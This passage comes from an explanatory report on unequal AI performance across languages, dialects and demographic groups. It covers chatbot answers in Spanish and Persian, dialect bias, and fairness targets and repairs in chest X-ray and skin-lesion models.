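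Some puzzles showed no gap, and on one puzzle GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did 25 points better in Chinese than in English. The gaps are from the worst level of difficulty for each language, so they overstate the typical difference.

*Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) tested five small and medium-sized open models on everyday requests for advice, covering 20 topics such as health and business. Another model graded the answers. Every model did best in English, and answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The gap does not seem to be simply a result of grader bias against Hindi, because English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English. However, the study used only 20 questions and an AI grader, so it is better evidence that a gap exists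 than of its size.

Two of the models, Sarvam-m and Magistral, came from the same Mistral model. Sarvam-m, which its developer tailored to India, did better in Hindi, while Magistral did better in Chinese and Portuguese. Further training on the right examples can therefore improve a model's performance in a language without building a new model. This supports the data explanation, but the developer has to choose to use those examples.

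### Spanish and Persian

Spanish is one of the seven languages with the most text in Chen and Jumelet's study, so it is a good test of whether plentiful data is enough. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots about voting in ten US states for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They judged 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. The gap was 7 points for GPT-5.5 and more than 20 for Meta's Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini.

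About two-thirds of the difference came from incomplete or unclear answers. A chatbot might give the right basic rule in Spanish but leave out a deadline or an accepted form of identification. Literal translation also confused some terms, such as polling places and county election offices. The researchers argue that the gap is unlikely to close as a by-product of better models, because the chatbots mostly left out information they had. They ran each question only once, so the results for individual chatbots are rough.

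A shortage of data may still contribute to the gaps, because a language can have plenty of text but little on a particular subject. ISD (2026) reports De la Fuente's suggestion that the chatbots had fewer Spanish sources to draw on. But the chatbots could use English sources and answer in Spanish. Instead, when a question contained a false claim about elections, about one in six Spanish answers linked to no source, compared with 3% of English answers.

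*Lost in Translation* (2026), a report by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, found a similar failure in Persian. In March 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none. When asked whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, Gemini described American casualties in its English answer, but its Persian answer discussed what might happen if a war broke out. The Persian answers were also less likely to identify slurs and conspiracy theories as antisemitic.

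ADL attributes part of the problem to data, since Persian text repeats these ideas more often than it challenges them. That could explain why a chatbot fails to recognize a slur, but it does not explain why a system that can report a war in English seems to lack that information in Persian. The study compared answers by close reading instead of scoring them, and relied mostly on machine translations of the Persian.

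### Dialects of English

A model's training data may include vast amounts of English but little of a particular dialect. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor showed in 2016 that language identification software did worse on tweets in African American English than on tweets associated with white speakers, and often classified the former as not English. A developer who uses such software to select English text for training will discard some of the dialect and so contribute to the shortage of data.

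More data can also preserve a gap if the labels are biased, as with the model that learned to judge job candidates from unfair ratings. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap and colleagues examined tweets that people had labeled as toxic or harmless, and found that the toxic labels were correlated with features of African American English. Classifiers trained on these tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its writer was African American. More tweets labeled the same way would not fix this, but annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the instructions told them which dialect it was probably in.

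To test for unequal treatment, researchers need texts that differ in dialect but not in meaning. Multi-VALUE, which Ziems, Held and colleagues released in 2023, produces them by applying grammatical rules to standard English. One rule might turn "she is tired" into "she tired", and another "he doesn't have any" into "he don't have no". The system covers 50 varieties of English and 189 features. Rules make large tests easy to build, but real speakers differ in vocabulary, style and how often they use each feature.

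*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) used Multi-VALUE and texts that people had rewritten by hand. Every model family tested, including GPT-5.5, solved fewer reasoning problems in African American English than in standard English. In nine smaller models, accuracy fell by about 3 points on average, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The tokenizer was not the main cause. African American English took only 0.07 more tokens per word, and when Yang made the models read one character at a time, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four.

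Yang also tested ten reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training so that it learns to give better ones. Yang gave each reward model the same problem in both dialects, followed by the same correct answer. Eight of the ten scored the two dialects measurably differently, but the difference was small and changed with the task. On average, scores were higher for standard English on algorithm problems and for African American English on logic and planning problems. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher by themselves than words found only in the standard English texts. These reward models do not penalize the dialect on every task, but their scores are too inconsistent to correct a gap left by earlier training. Yang did not train any models, so the study cannot show which stage of training creates the gap.

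A model can also understand a dialect and still judge its speakers unfairly. Linguists study such prejudice in people with the matched-guise test, in which listeners hear the same person speak in two dialects or languages and rate what they take to be two different speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the test for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They showed models texts in African American English and standard English, without mentioning race, and asked what the writer was like, what job they might have, and how a court should treat them.

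The models assigned less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. In hypothetical trials, they convicted these speakers 69% of the time, compared with 62% for speakers of standard English. In hypothetical murder cases, they sentenced them to death 28% of the time, compared with 23%. When asked directly about Black people, the newer models tended to say positive things. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers, so training that only improves comprehension may leave this harm in place. The newest model tested was GPT-4. Yang's tests include newer systems but measure scores for answers, not judgments about speakers.

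People who learned English as a second language may also get worse answers. For *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency. They tested 34 open models on 5,000 of the resulting 190,911 prompts. For most aspects of fluency, a one-point improvement on a four-point scale went with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. By comparison, a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The models did not copy spelling or grammar mistakes, but they answered poorly organized requests with less organized text.

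Some of this effect may have little to do with language. How fully the request developed its ideas was one of the aspects that mattered most, and anyone who sends a vague request is likely to get a worse answer. The prompts were also written by a model imitating learners' English. More text by non-native writers might not help, since the models often seem to understand the request and then match its style.

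### Consequences

Language failures have sometimes had serious consequences. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook's software translated his Arabic greeting "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". According to Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest, and police released him a few hours later. During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Facebook's parent company had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A 2022 review by the consultancy BSR, commissioned by the company, found that the company had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that language models' safeguards against harmful answers are also often weaker in low-resource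 languages.

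## Should repairs aim for equal performance? Evidence from medicine and cameras

Suppose a system makes errors on 5% of one group's cases and 15% of another's. A developer could equalize the rates by making the system worse for the first group, so that both groups get 15%. This is called levelling down, and it helps nobody. A different repair might reduce the second group's rate to 10% and leave the first group's at 5%. A developer whose only goal was equality would have to choose the first repair, because the second leaves the rates unequal.

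### Three possible targets

The most familiar target is equal error rates. A strict version, equalized odds, requires a diagnostic system to miss the same share of sick people and raise false alarms for the same share of healthy people in every group. The best argument for it is that patients with the same disease have the same claim to a correct diagnosis. Equalized odds also doesn't require people to agree on how many errors are acceptable.

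Another target is the best achievable result for the worst-served group. The developer calculates each group's average loss, a number that grows as the system's answers get worse, and chooses the model whose largest group loss is smallest. This target gives a developer no reason to level down, because making the system worse for the better-served group does not help the worst-served one. But it can favor a model that is much worse for most users and only slightly better for a few.

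A minimum standard for every group avoids that problem. Fairlearn calls its version bounded group loss, which requires the loss L(g) for every group g to stay within a limit chosen in advance, so that L(g) ≤ ζ. This suits safety equipment. If a car's camera system misses children more often than adults, missing more adults will not protect any children. Even equal rates are not good enough if both are dangerously high. But a company that chooses its own limit may choose a lenient one.

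The table applies the three targets to the example, with a limit of 10% for the minimum standard.

| Result | Group A errors | Group B errors | Equal? | Worst group's rate | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 5% | 15% | No | 15% | No |
| Levelled down | 15% | 15% | Yes | 15% | No |
| Improved for B | 5% | 10% | No | 10% | Yes |
| Compromise | 9% | 9% | Yes | 9% | Yes |

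Under the worst-group target, the developer would choose the compromise, although it nearly doubles group A's errors to reduce group B's by one in 100. The minimum standard permits either of the last two results, so the developer can choose the one with fewer errors overall. If the groups are the same size, that is the result with error rates of 5% for group A and 10% for group B.

The best reply in defense of equal performance is that people compete for some services. When software sets the order in which a doctor sees patients, a group whose illnesses it misses more often waits behind the others. Making the software miss more illness in the favored group could then move some patients from the disadvantaged group up the line. This reply does not apply to phones that fail to recognize some of their owners, because nobody gains when phones fail to recognize other owners too.

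### Chest X-rays: who gets a false all-clear

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied software that could sort patients in this way. They trained neural networks on each of three public collections of X-rays, from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Bethesda, and on all three combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of X-rays with a recorded disease that the network labeled "no finding".

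In the Boston data, the only collection with patients' race and insurance, underdiagnosis was more common among women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. The highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. In the Bethesda data, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but the figure for people over 80 came from only 37 images, and that hospital admits only patients with illnesses it is studying.

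The network generally raised fewer false alarms for the groups whose disease it missed more often. This would happen if it gave those groups' X-rays lower disease scores overall but applied the same threshold to everyone. A single threshold produces unequal errors in face recognition in a similar way.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on 117 chest X-ray models. It compared error rates at a shared threshold with the AUROC, which does not depend on any threshold. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. At the two hospitals that recorded race, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC. But in 107 models at the Boston hospital and 54 at Stanford,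 false alarm rates differed significantly by race. The median difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 disease-free X-rays in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

Among Boston patients under 40, the typical model raised false alarms on 13% of disease-free X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from white patients. It also detected disease in 50% of the Hispanic patients' X-rays that showed it, compared with 70% for white patients. A lower threshold for Hispanic patients would catch more disease but also cause more false alarms. Training on racially balanced data did not remove the gap in false alarms, so collecting more images may be the wrong repair here.

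The models may still rank some groups' X-rays less well than others'. In Boston, a racial difference in AUROC typically had to exceed about 0.08 to count as significant, but the median difference was 0.06. The differences in detection rates were not significant either, probably because far fewer images show any given disease. In 64 of the 117 models, ranking performance differed by age, so changing thresholds would not be enough.

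Separate thresholds also have practical problems. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that small groups have too little data to set a reliable threshold, and that the number of thresholds multiplies with each added trait. The categories in their Boston data (six for race, two for sex, five for age and three for insurance) would require 180 thresholds. People also describe their own race inconsistently. If a model ranks one group's images less accurately at every threshold, equalizing both kinds of error requires worsening results for the other group.

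Even with equal error rates, a system's all-clear can be far less reliable for one group than for another. Suppose a system misses 10% of disease cases and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy people in each of two groups of 1,000. If 500 people in the first group are sick, the system clears 500 people, of whom 50 (10%) are sick. If only 100 people in the second group are sick, it clears 820, of whom 10 (about 1%) are sick. When disease is more common in one group than another, only a perfect system can equalize all these rates at once.

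Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with doctors' written reports instead of from diagnostic labels. It was at least about as accurate as three radiologists on the three conditions the researchers highlighted, but the share of disease it missed varied more between groups than the radiologists' did, especially between white men and Black women. The comparison with radiologists used only 666 Stanford images. If the sample had the same racial makeup as the full collection, about 36 of those images came from Black patients, so the size of the racial gap is uncertain.

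### Skin disease: a repair that helped everyone

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, built a test set of 656 photographs of skin lesions, most taken with clinic smartphones at Stanford. A biopsy had shown whether each lesion was cancerous. They matched 207 photographs of dark skin with 208 of light skin by diagnosis and by the patient's age and sex, so that a different mix of diseases could not explain a gap in performance. They tested three algorithms and used the new photographs to fine-tune the two whose internal settings they could change. The table gives AUROC scores.

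| Algorithm | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

On dark skin, DeepDerm initially did no better than chance. At its original threshold, it caught 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin, while ModelDerm caught 41% and 12%. Fine-tuning on new, representative data closed the gap in AUROC and raised the scores for both groups, so the developer did not have to choose between equality and performance. Training methods designed to make DeepDerm fairer had not closed the gap without the new data. A hospital with different cameras and patients might not see the same gain.

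The photographs may be part of the problem. Dermatologists who judged the same pictures caught 72% of cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. Daneshjou and colleagues suggest that color balancing in cameras may contribute, and that redness is harder to photograph on dark skin. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) reproduced the skin-tone gap and the benefit of fine-tuning. It also found that algorithms did worse when a lesion was close in color to the skin around it, and that fine-tuning narrowed this gap too.

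Later evidence suggests a smaller average gap. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pooled results from earlier studies, put the difference in AUROC at 0.07. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant difference by skin type in any of their eight dermatology models. But a difference typically had to exceed 0.074 to count as significant, so their test could easily have missed a gap of 0.07.

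The mix of diseases may affect a model's accuracy more than skin tone does. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tested how well the features of a model trained on skin cancer could sort other conditions, such as eczema and infections. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each category equal weight, fell from 62% on familiar cancers to 21% on the new categories. With the diseases held roughly constant, the gap between skin tones was 14 percentage points, and the model did worst on the lightest skin. The skin-tone comparison had only 55 to 77 test images per group, and the two disease tests used different categories and image collections, so the figures are a rough guide to which problem is larger. They do show that a clinic with many eczema patients needs pictures of eczema as well as of dark skin. A model already trained on a wide range of skin conditions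 reached 41% with ten labeled examples per category.

### Training for the worst-served group

When new data are unavailable, a developer can change how a model learns from the existing data. The best-known method for the worst-group target is group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Group DRO is designed to minimize the highest group loss, max L(g), instead.

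Each group starts with a weight. At every training step, the software computes each group's loss on a batch of examples and multiplies the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets how quickly the weights change. It rescales the weights to add up to 1, then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. Suppose two groups start with weights of 50% each and have losses of 0.2 and 0.6. With η set to 1, which is unrealistically high but makes the effect visible, the weights become 40% and 60% after one step. If the losses stay the same, the weights become 31% and 69% after the next step. Errors on the worse-served group therefore count for more and more in training until that group's loss falls.

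The method requires a group label for every training example, and many medical datasets do not include race. Data balancing is a simpler alternative that also uses group labels. It just samples examples from smaller groups more often, so that every group appears equally often in training.

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared nine methods on the Boston and Stanford X-rays. No method, including Group DRO, did better than simple balancing for the worst-served group. One possible reason is that a large model can nearly memorize its training images, which leaves little difference in loss between groups for Group DRO to act on. Two methods that work without group labels, by giving more weight to examples on which the model does poorly, tended to do worse than balancing.

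Some of the other methods penalized the model for unequal error rates. As Zhang and colleagues increased the penalty, the gaps between racial and ethnic groups shrank to zero, but no group's results improved on any measure, and with a heavy penalty the AUROC fell sharply for every group. This was worse than the 15% and 15% in the opening example, because performance fell even for the worst-served group.

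Some gaps may also reflect bad labels or harder cases. Software extracted the labels from doctors' written reports. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports labeled "no finding" and agreed with only 64% of the labels. The labels were least accurate for patients over 80, for whom the models also performed worst. Older patients often have several illnesses at once, which makes their X-rays harder to read. Forcing the error rates to match could fit the model to mistakes in the labels, or make it worse for younger patients without helping older ones.

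### When a small gap means poor service

A language model can have a small performance gap between groups because it serves all of them badly. For *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026), people from six dialect regions rewrote 400 test questions and statements in their own varieties of Vietnamese. The researchers then gave ten models the standard and dialect versions. The table compares average scores over four tasks in standard Vietnamese with those in the dialect of Quang Binh, Quang Tri and Hue in central Vietnam, which caused the largest average drop in scores.

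| Model | Standard Vietnamese | Central dialect | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vistral-7B | 51.3 | 47.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.8 | 56.4 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 75.9 | 1.9 |

Vistral-7B, a model adapted to Vietnamese, has a much smaller gap than Qwen2.5-3B. But a speaker of the central dialect would get better answers from Qwen2.5-3B, so a buyer who compared only the gaps would choose the wrong model for that speaker. GPT-4o has a small gap and high scores for both varieties. The scores are approximate because reviewers fully approved only 58% of the rewrites as authentic dialect, but the difference between 48 and 56 points is large enough to illustrate the problem.

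### Does a repair survive at another hospital?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, got better results from fairness methods than Zhang and colleagues had. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays. With ordinary training, models for detecting an enlarged heart had rates of missed cases that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group DRO and another method closed this gap with little loss of AUROC.

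Zhang and colleagues tried to equalize both missed disease and false alarms across groups, while Yang and colleagues concentrated on whichever error would leave a sick patient untreated. Equalizing one kind of error is easier, and it can be the right choice when that error causes most of the harm. But among models that looked for any sign of disease, those with smaller gaps between groups in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in how well the predicted risks matched the true ones. Yang and colleagues also warn that enforcing equalized odds, which means equal rates of both errors across groups, often achieves equality by making performance worse.

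They then tested the Boston models on X-rays from five other collections, including ones from Spain and Vietnam. Models with high overall accuracy in Boston usually had high accuracy elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient trait, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere had only a weak positive relationship. For fluid around the lungs, however, a small age gap in Boston almost always came with a small one elsewhere.

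At Stanford, a model trained there gave sick women and sick men a false all-clear at almost the same rate. When the researchers ran it on the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. A buyer in Boston could not have predicted the resulting gap of about 3 points from the Stanford results.

Choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital was therefore not the best way to get a fair model elsewhere. Yang and colleagues had more success with models whose internal features contained little information about patients' age, race or sex. One method trains a second network to guess a patient's group from those features, while the main model learns to make the guesses fail. Using such models lowered the average gap at new hospitals but did not eliminate it, and would be a mistake for diseases in which age or sex affects the risk.

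When Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test such models at outside hospitals. The researchers recommend that hospitals keep measuring each group's results after they start using a model.
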